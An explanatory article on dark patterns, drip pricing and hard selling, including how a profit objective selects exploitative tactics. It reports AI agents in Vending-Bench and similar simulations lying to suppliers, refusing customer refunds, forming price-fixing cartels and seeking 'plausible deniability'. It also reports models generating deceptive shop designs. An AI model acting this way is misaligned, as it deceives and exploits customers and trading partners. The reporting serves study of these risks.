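# Dark patterns, hard selling and the exploitation of customer biases by profit-seeking agents

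## What dark patterns and hard selling are, and why a profit goal leads to them

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people into choices they would not make if they understood them and could choose freely. Familiar examples from online shopping include a countdown clock that restarts when it reaches zero, an insurance box that is already ticked, and a subscription that takes one click to start but a phone call to cancel. Hard selling is an older practice that can also happen offline. It means pressing customers to buy through urgency, persistence, guilt or repeated offers, and they can usually see that it is happening. Both practices raise revenue by exploiting customers' haste, ignorance or distress, or biases that most people share, and much of both is lawful or not clearly unlawful.

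Such tactics are often chosen by someone other than the person or business that profits from them. The owner is the business, or the person in it, who sets the goal. An agent works toward that goal on the owner's behalf, and may be a bank clerk with a sales target, a web designer or an AI system. An operator is a business that deploys an AI model to its customers and writes the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, which customers do not see. An owner seldom has to ask for a false countdown. Asking for more sales can be enough, partly because buyers have biases that a tactic can exploit, and partly because choosing the best-selling tactic from a large set can favor one that exploits them.

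### Brignull's term and the biases behind it

The term "dark patterns" dates from July 2010, when Harry Brignull, a user-experience designer, was preparing a conference talk and asked the readers of a blog for examples. *Dark Patterns* (Brignull, 2010) distinguished these designs, which are carefully made by someone who understands psychology, from ordinary bad design, which comes from laziness or mistakes. His first examples included budget airlines that added insurance to the basket unasked, and supermarkets that bundled goods in different sizes so that shoppers could not compare prices. He deliberately left out scams because he was interested in the tricks of legitimate firms. In Deceptive Patterns' *Types of deceptive pattern*, he later described his early list as a rallying cry rather than a rigorous classification, and many rival classifications have appeared since. The practices below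 are among the best known.

| Pattern | Everyday example | Bias it works on |
|---|---|---|
| False urgency | A timer counts down to the end of an offer, then restarts when the page reloads | Loss aversion, scarcity bias |
| Preselection | An airline adds travel insurance to the basket unasked | Default effect |
| False discount | A shop shows an inflated "previous" price beside the real one | Anchoring |
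| Hidden cost | A handling charge appears on the last page of the checkout | Sunk cost |
| Obstruction | A gym takes sign-ups online and cancellations only by phone | Inattention |
| Confirmshaming | The button for declining reads "No thanks, I like paying full price" | Framing |

In *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) matched each pattern they found to the bias it exploits. The default effect is the tendency to keep a preset option out of inertia. The sunk cost fallacy leads people to continue with something because they have already invested in it. For example, a buyer who has just typed in an address and a card number will probably accept the $2.99 for "care and handling" that one florist added at the last step. They attributed the effect of countdown timers to scarcity bias, the tendency to value a thing more because it is running out. Loss aversion, the greater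 weight people give to a loss than to an equal gain, is closely related, since a timer makes a discount seem like something the shopper already has and is about to lose.

Anchoring is the tendency to rely on the first figure one sees. The European Commission's *Sweeps*, a page of results from official inspections of online shops, describes a product that sold for €19.48 until the day before Black Friday. The shop then raised the price to €21.66 and displayed a "previous" price of €28.81, so an 11% increase looked like a 24% discount.

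Obstruction is less clearly tied to bias. Mathur and colleagues do not link it to any bias, and a long queue on the cancellation line makes leaving harder even for a perfectly rational customer. Inattention also helps keep customers subscribed, because a small monthly charge is easy to overlook.

### How common they are

Mathur and colleagues also made the first large count. Their crawler visited 11,286 English-language shopping sites, where it opened product pages, put goods in the cart and went on to the checkout. Software sorted the text into clusters, which the researchers read through by hand. They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, or 11.1% of the sites visited. The most common were low-stock messages (581 sites) and countdown timers (361 sites). Popular sites were more likely to have a dark pattern. The team also identified 22 outside companies that sell such features ready-made.

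The 11% figure is a minimum, because the method detected only wording and missed tricks of color and layout. It found hidden costs on only five sites, probably because shops often reveal them after the buyer has entered delivery details, and the crawler stopped at the checkout page. To check for false claims, the researchers returned every four hours for five days to sites with changing displays. They confirmed deception on 183 sites, about one in seven of those with a dark pattern.

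Official inspections since then have produced higher figures. In 2022 authorities from 25 European countries checked 399 web shops for three kinds of dark pattern and found at least one on 148 of them (37%). Fake countdown timers appeared on 42 shops. The latest European sweep covered 314 traders during the November and December 2025 sales. The European Commission reports that 18% used pressure selling, such as timers or scarcity claims, and that over half of these cases appeared misleading. Another 10% added unavoidable fees late in the purchase. The Irish regulator CCPC (2026) reports that 36% of the traders tried to put optional items in the basket, and four in ten of those did so without clearly asking for consent.

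Dark patterns appear to be more common among traders that sell subscriptions. ICPEN (2024), a network of consumer protection agencies, examined 642 such traders and found at least one dark pattern at 75.7% of them. The European Commission (2023) put the share at 97% for the most popular websites and apps in the EU. The range from 11% to 97% reflects differences in samples and definitions more than any trend. Broad definitions include nagging and forced registration, and inspectors who check a site by hand see things that a text crawler cannot. A dark pattern counted in these studies is not necessarily illegal. The ICPEN review did not report whether the practices broke the law in the countries concerned, according to an official notice reposted in beSpacific's *Results of Review of Use of Dark Patterns Affecting Subscription Services, Privacy*.

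### Persuasion, manipulation and fraud

Many features that raise sales are not dark patterns. Mathur and colleagues give the examples of a returns policy and several photographs of the same product, which encourage people to buy by giving them information or lowering the risk of a mistake. Similarly, a seller who persuades on the merits offers reasons that bear on whether the product suits the customer, and the customer can weigh them.

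*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an easily applied test for manipulation in sales conversations. A seller may push one option by arguing from its qualities. The push becomes exploitative when the seller uses something the customer has disclosed, such as anxiety or money trouble, as a reason to take the option, decide now or stop asking other people. Expressing sympathy or explaining what things cost is not exploitative in itself.

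Fraud involves knowingly lying to get someone's money. Some dark patterns come close to it, and the CCPC lists several that are illegal in the EU: adding items without consent, falsely claiming that a product is running out, displaying prices misleadingly, and hiding extra fees until the end of the purchase.

Many other tactics contain no false statement. A countdown may be real. Mathur and colleagues class confirmshaming buttons as neither covert nor deceptive. A lender that makes a fourth offer to someone who has just mentioned being short of money may be telling the truth every time. Most lawful but harmful tactics are of this kind, because rules against deception rarely apply to them, though some countries also prohibit practices that are unfair without being false. How much harm a tactic does depends heavily on the customer. A fake "only two left" notice costs most shoppers a few euros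 and mildly annoys them, while a truthful loan offer can do far more damage to a person already in debt.

### How a test selects the false countdown

Web shops usually settle design questions with an A/B test, in which software sends visitors at random to one of two versions of a page and counts how many buy. In an invented example, a shop sends 20,000 visitors to each version. On the honest page, 4.0% of them buy, or 800 people. The second page is identical except for a countdown to a deadline that does not exist, and 4.6% buy, or 920 people. The gap is about three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The shop keeps the second page and takes 6,000 extra orders over the next million visitors.

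The two pages differ only in the false claim, so the test measures fairly precisely how many additional sales the claim produces. These look like any other sales to the tester, because no metric records whether buyers regret them. A buyer who returns the goods may show up in the returns figures weeks later, after the test has closed. Buyers who are unhappy but keep the goods are not counted, nor are those who would have bought anyway but chose badly in a hurry. Ranking the pages by orders net of returns and complaints would be an improvement, but it would still miss any harm that customers do not act on.

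Further tests can then refine the trick, for instance by comparing a five-minute timer with a fifteen-minute one. Competition adds to the pressure, because if both shops earn the same on each order, the one with the countdown makes 15% more per visitor and can pay 15% more for advertisements. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* draws an analogy between firms competing over a measurable stand-in for value and an AI system searching for the highest score. In both cases, the measure can diverge from the goal it stands for.

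In this story, a person had to write the false countdown and might have hesitated to do it. If an AI agent drafts and tests its own pages, that hesitation may disappear. The agent may produce deceptive designs even without testing, because language models learn from a web full of them. *Generative Artificial Intelligence & Conversational Agents*, a 2026 review by Zinke-Wehlmann, describes an experiment in which models given neutral instructions built websites that consistently contained at least one deceptive pattern.

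### The unethical optimization principle

*An unethical optimization principle* (Beale, Battey and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem mathematically. In its model, an AI searches a large set of strategies, such as ways to price car insurance, for the one with the highest risk-adjusted return. A small share of the strategies, η, is "unethical" in a purely economic sense, meaning that customers, courts or regulators may penalize the firm if they find out, through fines, compensation or a boycott. The AI does not know which strategies these are. According to the principle, it is then disproportionately likely to choose an unethical one, unless its objective allows enough for the risk.

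For a strategy *s*, let A(*s*) be the return that the AI estimates, C(*s*) the later penalty, T(*s*) the true return and Q(*s*) the remaining error in the estimate. Then

T(*s*) = A(*s*) − C(*s*) + Q(*s*),

with C(*s*) equal to zero for every ethical strategy. The main assumption is that T − Q has the same distribution in both groups. Put loosely, unethical strategies do neither better nor worse than ethical ones once the penalties have arrived. Before the penalties arrive they must therefore look better, and the average size of that illusion, Δ, is the average penalty. Their estimated returns also vary more, by a factor of 1 + γ, because penalties differ from one strategy to the next.

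Choosing the strategy with the highest apparent return makes a small advantage matter more. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 strategies are unethical, returns follow a bell curve, and the unethical strategies appear to return half a standard deviation more on average. This advantage is modest near the middle of the curve, where 69% of unethical strategies beat the ethical average, compared with 50% of ethical ones. But the best of the 10,000 is around 3.8 standard deviations above the ethical average, and an unethical strategy is between six and seven times as likely as an ethical one to exceed that level. Since one strategy in ten is unethical, the chance that the best one is unethical is a little over 40%.

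Simulations in the 2019 preprint *An Unethical Optimization Principle*, by Beale, Battey and colleagues, agree with this estimate. Each run had 10,000 strategies, a tenth of them unethical.

| Apparent advantage of unethical strategies | Chance that the best is unethical, bell curve | Same, with somewhat fatter tails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Mean higher by half a standard deviation | 41% | 20% |
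| Spread larger by 20% | 54% | 34% |
| Both | 87% | 50% |

Beale and colleagues measure the effect by dividing the odds that the chosen strategy is unethical by the odds for a strategy picked at random. If this ratio is 10, the AI has about a 35% chance of adopting an unethical strategy when 5% of the available strategies are unethical, and about a 9% chance when 1% are. With bell-curve returns, the ratio keeps growing as the search widens, roughly with the logarithm of the number of strategies, and the AI becomes almost certain to choose an unethical one. With fat-tailed returns, where extreme results are common, the ratio levels off at (1 + γ)^ν, where γ is the extra spread and a smaller ν means a fatter tail. It levels off because luck produces enormous returns among ethical and unethical strategies alike, so a fixed edge makes little difference. For ν = 7, the limit is about 1.4 when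 the extra spread is 5%, and about 17 when it is 50%.

Robert MacKay, one of the mathematicians behind the paper, said in Axios' *Rooting out AI bias* (2020) that if a tactic that people will see as unethical brings an advantage, it is "quite likely the machine learning is going to find it". When unethical strategies had both advantages in the bell-curve simulation, they made up 39% of the top 200, against 10% of the whole set. This concentration is of some use to an owner or a regulator, who can read the highest-ranked strategies instead of all of them.

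Beale and colleagues call their model deliberately oversimplified and warn against trusting precise estimates from it. It treats strategies as independent random draws, but real strategies come in families with similar payoffs, and an AI system trained to refuse certain tactics does not draw at random. The model's conclusion also depends on a trick's apparent advantage. If customers spot the trick at once and leave, it has no advantage, and the search is no more likely to pick it than any other strategy.

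For lawful but harmful selling, the larger problem is how the model defines "unethical". A tactic that hurts customers counts as ethical if it never costs the firm anything. The AI's estimate of the tactic's return is then correct, and its search has found what the owner asked for. Subtracting expected fines from the objective would not change the result, because the tactic incurs none.

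## AI models told to run a business or maximize sales

Much of the evidence on how AI agents behave under a profit goal comes from a simulated vending machine. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a language model $500 and one machine in San Francisco, and scores it on the money in its bank account after a simulated year. The startup built the test to find out whether a model could run a business over thousands of steps without losing track. Since early 2026, the company has also reported how the models treated suppliers, rivals and customers.

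### How the simulation works

The model plays Charles Paxton, an agent working for a firm named Vendings and Stuff. It searches the internet for wholesalers, emails them to agree on prices, moves delivered stock from storage to the machine and sets the retail prices. The site costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

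Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to change the deal after the agent has accepted it, and even the honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries arrive late, and reliable suppliers go out of business. Unhappy customers can write at any time to demand a refund, which comes out of the agent's balance.

Under the system prompt, the agent is judged "solely" on its bank account balance at the end of the year. According to Andon Labs, sales depend on factors such as the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price. None of these reflects how the agent has treated earlier customers, so refusing a refund appears to save the whole amount without reducing later sales. In Beale and colleagues' terms, the tactic carries no penalty, and its apparent return is its true return.

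A second version, Vending-Bench Arena, places several agents at the same location, each with its own machine and score. They can email one another, trade and send money. Customers nearly always buy the cheapest option, which leads to price wars and gives the agents a reason to agree to keep prices up. The solo test has no rival machines, so an agent cannot form a cartel there. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, agents in the July 2026 round knew that their rivals were AI systems, but human aliases hid which model ran each machine.

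### Opus 4.6 and the "whatever it takes" problem

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ended the solo test with an average balance of about $8,018, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro made just under $5,500. Inc. reports that Opus 4.6 lied to customers about refunds, and that it once offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then reconsidered. According to the website Claude World, the model's own review of the year listed "Refund Avoidance" as a winning strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars. Even a saving of $800 would be only about a tenth of its average final balance.

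Lies to suppliers could be worth more, because they lower the cost of everything the agent sells. Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it was a loyal customer buying more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, when it had also been ordering from competitors. The supplier cut its prices by 40%, and the agent then placed only one more order.

In the Arena, Opus 4.6 recruited its three competitors into a price-fixing cartel. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and the model congratulated itself on its "pricing coordination". Opus 4.6 also sent rivals to expensive suppliers, denied doing so several simulated months later, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to competitors that badly needed stock.

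The instructions may explain part of this. According to Claude World, the prompt told the agent to "Do whatever it takes". An employee whose manager said this, and added that only the bank balance would count, might reasonably conclude that the manager did not mind a few lies. A model trained to follow instructions could conclude the same, and the experiment would then mainly measure how it responds to a reckless order.

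In a Harvard Business School study with a more neutral brief, professor Eugene Soltes and PhD student Harper Jung asked agents to run a simulated vending machine business for a year and maximize its profits. They neither told the agents to cut legal or ethical corners nor forbade it. Boles reports in *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* that the experiment covered 20 AI models, which lied, denied refunds and colluded on prices. Soltes told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that the misconduct "was not an accident" and that the agents had chosen it to maximize profitability.

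A flaw in one company's training is unlikely to explain results from 20 models. The wording of the prompt is also hard to blame, unless not mentioning ethics counts as encouragement. Many real owners wouldn't mention it either. A shopkeeper who tells an agent to increase profits will probably not think to add that customers with valid complaints should get refunds.

Models collude with even less prompting. *Emergent Price-Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* describes a far simpler market in which three buyers and three sellers, all language models, traded for eight rounds. The prompts told agents how to send messages and that they could stay silent by sending an empty one. With every model tested, sellers still formed cartels without being told to.

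### Opus 4.8: better behaved and less profitable

The results for Claude Opus 4.8, which followed in May 2026, at first suggested that honesty reduces profits. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the deception or power-seeking that recent Claude models had shown. The model still fixed prices, but less often. It earned much less than earlier Opus models, and in the Arena it lost to both Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

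Most of its losses were unrelated to honesty. The model sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It often left the machine mostly empty. In the Arena, it priced Coke well above its competitors and did not lower the price when sales stopped, because it had settled on "premium positioning". It rewrote the same strategy document around a hundred times per run.

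The model did much better when Andon Labs reduced how much it reasoned before acting. The company thinks this is because long reasoning fills the model's memory, which it must then compress, losing details each time. If so, good conduct was probably not the main reason for the low profits, since better memory would hardly help if it were.

Bargaining is the one weakness on the list that may be connected with honesty. Opus 4.7, which lied to suppliers, talked them down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Some of the difference could come from those lies and some from persistence.

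The reasons Opus 4.8 gave for behaving well are less reassuring than the behavior. It turned down one cartel as "risky and probably against the rules". Before joining another, it considered whether another agent might report it, since the Arena has a tool for reporting unfair behavior. It decided that the rules did not clearly forbid coordination, raised its main drink prices by about 34%, and threatened rivals with a price war if they undercut the agreed price. Andon Labs contrasts this reasoning with that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, which had written that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains.

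An agent that holds back only because it fears punishment will hold back less when a tactic is lawful. Price fixing is a crime in the United States, so such an agent has a reason to avoid it. Refusing a small refund or making a fourth sales offer rarely carries a comparable risk.

### Fable 5 and awareness of the simulation

Opus 4.8 often identified its environment as a simulation, which raises a doubt about all the Vending-Bench results. If the customers are fictional, cheating them harms nobody, and a model might treat the exercise as a game in which bluffing is allowed.

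Claude Fable 5 provides the clearest support for this objection. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". In one run it ruled out price fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a price agreement to a rival, which it thought could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". It also lied to a supplier about a lower quote from a competitor, and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so it could dictate the rival's prices.

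But Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to get it to. The insurer was as fictional as the customers, so the model's awareness of the simulation cannot fully explain its behavior. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily an act could be detected, since quiet collusion and soft deception are harder to spot than outright fraud. The company warns against reading too much into a single evaluation.

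Awareness can also make a model more careful. Opus 4.8 sometimes considered what penalty the designers might have programmed for misconduct, and declined for that reason. Learning how an agent treats real customers requires trials with real customers, and the little evidence from such trials suggests poor control of spending rather than exploitation. In December 2025, Claude agents ran a kiosk in the offices of the Wall Street Journal. According to Futurism, they bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business. These were older agents, and a newer one might be more careful with money and harder on its customers.

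The small number of runs also limits these comparisons. Across five Arena runs, only Fable 5 proposed a cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join one, but GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this wide would still occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents. After allowing for this, its rate of emails about coordination was still more than twice that of Opus 4.8.

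Despite its schemes, it finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena, and well below Opus 4.7 in the solo test.

### Opus 5 in the solo test and in the Arena

Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, averaged $11,182 in the solo test and topped the leaderboard. In the July 24 Arena round, it came second with about $7,000, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with about $3,200.

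Press reports have conflated the two results. TechFeed summarizes a RuntimeWire article whose headline claimed that Opus 5 had colluded with rival agents to win a year-long business simulation. Opus 5 colluded in the Arena but did not win there. It led the solo test, where collusion was impossible. That lead was uncertain because the top two models' ranges overlap. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged $9,619, with a margin of about $1,300, and the margin for Opus 5 was about $2,100.

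Opus 5's conduct in the Arena was nonetheless among the worst on record. It proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it also broke 11 truces with other agents, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 one. It recognized that price fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later proposed that the agents divide up the products or set minimum prices, both forms of the same offense.

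Opus 5 paid out $8.54 in refunds over the six Arena runs, or about $1.42 per simulated year, which is close to never paying. Refund requests are not always justified, so the low total does not prove that every refusal was wrong, but it is hard to believe that a business with thousands of dollars in earnings owed its customers so little. TechRepublic suggests that an agent with a hard business target may learn that complaints don't affect the outcome. That would be true in Vending-Bench, where the final balance shows only the money saved. Even with these savings, Opus 5 did not finish ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

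Anthropic describes Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on its automated behavioral audit, a set of tests for misconduct across many situations. A model may do well on such an audit because it behaves well in most conversations, yet still behave badly when it has to pursue one number for a simulated year. An owner who wants such a model to run a shop learns more from how it runs a shop than from its average across unrelated tests.

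### The GPT models and the latest results

For much of 2026, OpenAI's models were the main evidence that an agent could do well without cheating. In April, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays a statement by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that GPT-5.5 had used clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman had an interest in the comparison, but Andon Labs, which ran the test, agrees with him. Its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published in September, reports that the prices GPT-5.5 cited to suppliers were real and that GPT-6 Astra, a later model, never lied.

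The same post reported that GPT-6 Sol, a much cheaper model than Astra, was the first GPT model the testers had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods it was never charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. The testers counted a false figure as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose. They did not count memory lapses, which are common.

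Some of the plainest examples come from Claude Opus 5.5, which lied to suppliers about what it was paying. In one run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices for months, though it had used that distributor for only about three weeks. In another, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had just refused. The competing supplier matched the false price, which cut the cost of each can by 26%. Yet the same model considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, and it never joined a cartel.

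| Model | Average solo balance | Conduct toward suppliers and customers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented competing quotes, paid almost no refunds in the Arena |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Lied to suppliers, denied refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
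| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied to suppliers, avoided refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Cited real prices |

The most and least profitable models in the table were both honest. An agent can evidently do very well without lying, but the table does not show how much any model gained from lying, because the models also differ in skill. Andon Labs finds that the best performers work steadily throughout the year and are good at finding low prices, by negotiating persistently or changing suppliers. A better test would run the same model twice, with and without a rule against deception, and compare the balances.

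An owner who compared these models only on cost and earnings could easily choose a dishonest one, because neither figure reflects a model's lies. A simulated year costs $104 in computing fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with Astra, and GPT-6 Sol earns 93% as much as Astra, so it looks like the better choice even though it lies.

### Shop pages, sales pitches and haggling

Most of the victims in Vending-Bench are suppliers and rival operators. Agents also harm customers by refusing refunds and fixing prices, but an agent running a vending machine cannot design a checkout page or persuade a hesitant buyer the way an assistant with a hidden sales goal can. Other experiments let models do these things.

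*Deception at Scale* examined 1,296 online shop components written by language models, such as discount displays and consent requests. In the first of its two studies, more than half of the components contained at least one deceptive design. Many of these designs relied on color or on hiding important information, which the text-based crawler of Mathur and colleagues could not detect. Prompts that stressed business interests, such as increasing sales, produced more deceptive designs than prompts that did not.

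A small business that asks an AI model for a high-converting checkout page may get a preselected box or a faint "decline" button, and the owner may not recognize either one as a trick.

Models can also be trained to sell, which changes the model itself and not just its behavior in one task. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou had language models write sales pitches for products. Other language models, playing customers with different backgrounds, chose the pitches they preferred, and the researchers then trained the sellers on the winning pitches. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The 14.0% is a relative increase, so if 10% of pitches had misdescribed the product before training, 11.4% would do so afterward.

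As in the A/B test with the false countdown, nobody rewarded lying directly, but pitches that exaggerated a product won slightly more often, and training taught the models to write similar ones. The simulated customers never received the product, so they could not discover that a claim was false and hold it against the seller. Real customers sometimes can, which would make exaggeration less effective for goods that are easy to judge after purchase. Exaggeration would lose less of its advantage for supplements or financial products, where buyers may never learn whether the pitch was accurate. The models in the experiment were also small, and larger ones might follow the instruction to be truthful more reliably.

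Agents that bargain can also use displays of emotion. *EvoEmo* (2025), by Long and colleagues, develops policies for which emotion a buyer's agent should show at each stage of a negotiation. It tests a set of policies, keeps those that bring the best deals, and recombines them into new ones over many generations. Agents with the resulting policies closed more deals, reached agreement faster and saved the buyer more money than agents that showed one fixed emotion or had no emotional strategy.

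The agent does not need to feel angry or disappointed for this to work, because the policy selects an emotion only for its effect on the price. Both sides in these negotiations were language models, so the gains may not carry over to people. The method is not specific to buyers, however. A seller could evolve its emotional displays in the same way against customers who are tired, embarrassed or afraid of missing a bargain, without deciding in advance which of those feelings to exploit.

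## Ticket fees shown only at checkout

Most customers in the experiments with AI sellers were simulated. Some of the best evidence of what a tactic earns from real buyers comes from StubHub, an American ticket resale website. In 2015 it showed several million visitors its fees either at the start or only at checkout, and compared the sales.

Drip pricing means showing a low price first and adding unavoidable charges later in the purchase. Partitioned pricing is the broader practice of splitting one price into a base price and separate surcharges, even if the buyer sees them all at once, as in "$100 plus $15 service fee". "Junk fee" is a looser, political term for a mandatory charge that a seller hides or that gives the customer little in return. A hotel's compulsory $40 "resort fee" might qualify even if the hotel announces it on the first page.

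### The StubHub experiment

From January 2014, StubHub showed prices with all fees included. Between August 19 and August 31, 2015, it randomly assigned half of its American visitors to a version of the site that left the fees out until checkout. The buyer's fee was about 15% of the ticket price, plus any shipping. Both groups could buy the same seats at the same total price. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) compares how the two groups behaved.

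| Measure | Late fees compared with upfront fees |
|---|---|
| Spending per visitor over the experiment | 21% higher |
| Visitors who bought at least once | 14% more |
| Spending per buyer | 5% higher |
| Chance of clicking on a ticket | 19% higher |
| Chance of completing the purchase at checkout | 45% lower |

The last row shows that many people noticed the fee and left. Only 18.5% of people in the late-fee group who reached checkout completed the purchase, compared with 33.4% in the group that saw the full price from the start. Sales still rose because many more people in the late-fee group reached checkout.

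Showing fees only at checkout also led people to buy better seats, and the group that saw fees late was more likely to choose the first four rows. The researchers attribute at least 28% of the extra revenue to more expensive tickets. The true share is probably higher, because showing fees late also draws in some buyers who would otherwise have bought nothing, and they tend to choose cheaper seats, which lowers the group's average.

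The two groups competed for the same tickets, which could have exaggerated the effect. If showing fees late only made people buy sooner, they could have left fewer good seats for the other group. An earlier StubHub test avoided this problem by varying the display by event. In 2012 the site showed full prices for 33 of 99 Major League Soccer games, and visitors were about 12% less likely to buy tickets to those games, though this result is less certain (p = 0.076).

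Blake and colleagues describe a study of more than 34,000 online customers of a German cinema chain, in which the chain hid a surcharge for 3D films until checkout. More customers started a purchase and more dropped out, and the two effects canceled. One possible reason for the difference from StubHub is that a filmgoer has usually settled on one film and has only one price to reconsider, while a StubHub buyer has to search through hundreds of seats again.

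On September 1, 2015, the day after the experiment ended, StubHub began showing fees only at checkout across the whole site. Its sellers soon adapted by listing more front-row seats and setting round base prices more often.

### Why a late fee works

Suppose a fan is willing to spend $100. If the site includes fees upfront, she picks a seat that the seller listed at $87, because the site displays it at about $100. If the site adds fees only at checkout, she sees just the sellers' prices and picks a seat listed at $100. That first price becomes her anchor, and she compares seats as if there were no fee.

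At checkout the price becomes $115. She could go back and find the $87 seat, but she has already chosen a seat, logged in and perhaps told a friend. The sunk cost fallacy and loss aversion make her more likely to pay.

Going back is also tedious, because the listings still leave out the fee and the buyer has to add it to each price herself. Fewer than a quarter of the buyers who saw the fee only at checkout went back to look for cheaper seats. Buyers in this group were twice as likely as those shown it upfront to view three or more listings, which suggests that some went through the checkout repeatedly to find out what a ticket cost.

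People give surcharges too little weight even when they can see them. In *Divide and Prosper* (1998), a laboratory study by Vicki Morwitz, Eric Greenleaf and Eric Johnson, students reacted less to a surcharge stated as a percentage than to one stated in dollars, probably because converting a percentage takes effort, so people guess or ignore it. Other studies have found that eBay buyers respond more to an item's list price than to its shipping cost. Splitting a price into a base price and a surcharge, known as partitioned pricing, can therefore raise sales even when both are shown from the start. Drip pricing, which reveals the surcharge later, also anchors buyers on the lower price and makes them feel that leaving would waste the effort they have already made.

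Surprise seems to explain only part of the effect of late fees on StubHub, though the data cannot show how much each bias contributed. Late fees raised spending by 15% among people who had visited the site at least ten times recently, compared with about 22% among newer visitors. After the whole site switched to late fees, people who had already experienced them spent as much as people seeing them for the first time. Frequent visitors may differ from others in income or enthusiasm, so this evidence is weaker than the main result. Late fees also did not seem to drive buyers away, since those who had paid them were slightly less likely to leave StubHub over the following year.

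### Why competition may not cure it

In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson explained why an honest competitor can fail to win customers by exposing a hidden fee. Their model concerns add-ons that a careful customer can avoid, such as hotel parking.

In an invented example, two hotels each spend $100 to provide a room and nothing extra to provide parking. Both charge $40 for parking and mention it only on arrival. Half of the guests are naive. They do not think about parking when they book, and they pay the $40. The other, more careful half expect the charge and use a nearby garage for $15. Competition pushes the room rate down to $80. At that rate each hotel breaks even, because it gains $20 on every naive guest and loses $20 on every careful one. Including parking, naive guests pay $120 and careful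 guests pay $95.

Suppose one hotel decides to be honest, charging $100 with parking included and advertising its competitor's $40 parking fee. Guests who miss the advertisement compare $80 with $100 and choose the competitor. Those who read it also choose the competitor, because they learn that they can book the $80 room and park in the garage for a total of $95. The honest hotel would lose money on every guest if it matched $95, so its advertising only teaches guests how to save money at the competitor.

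Whether hiding the fee works depends on how many guests are naive. If only a quarter were, the parking fee would fund a $10 discount instead of $20. The room would cost $90, and careful guests would pay $105 for the room and the garage, so they would choose the honest hotel at $100. In general, hiding the fee survives competition when the share of naive customers multiplied by the fee exceeds the cost of avoiding it.

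Blake and colleagues point out that ticket fees do not fit this model exactly, because buyers cannot avoid them. A fan who learns that one site charges a $15 fee has no cheaper way around it on that site, so a competitor with a slightly lower total should attract her. But this only works for people who compare totals, and many compare the first prices they see.

For about twenty months, StubHub included all fees in its listed prices and said so in prominent notices, while Ticketmaster and others added fees at checkout. Ferguson (2026) writes in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* that this put StubHub at such a disadvantage that it gave up the practice. Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, which had just sued StubHub, but his account is consistent with the company's own experiment. A rule that binds every seller removes the disadvantage,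 which may explain why StubHub publicly supported one.

There are good reasons to show a breakdown next to the total and to price real extras separately, but they don't justify showing an unavoidable fee only at checkout. An itemized bill lets a fan see how much of the price goes to the platform and how much to the seller. Optional charges let people pay only for what they use, so a passenger with a small backpack does not subsidize one with three suitcases. Higher spending may also attract more sellers to a ticket site and give buyers more choice, which makes the overall effect on buyers hard to calculate.

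### The American rule

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees* took effect on May 12, 2025, and covers live-event tickets and short-term lodging. A business that displays a price must also show the total, which the FTC defines as "the maximum total of all fees or charges a consumer must pay". The total must be the most prominent price on the page.

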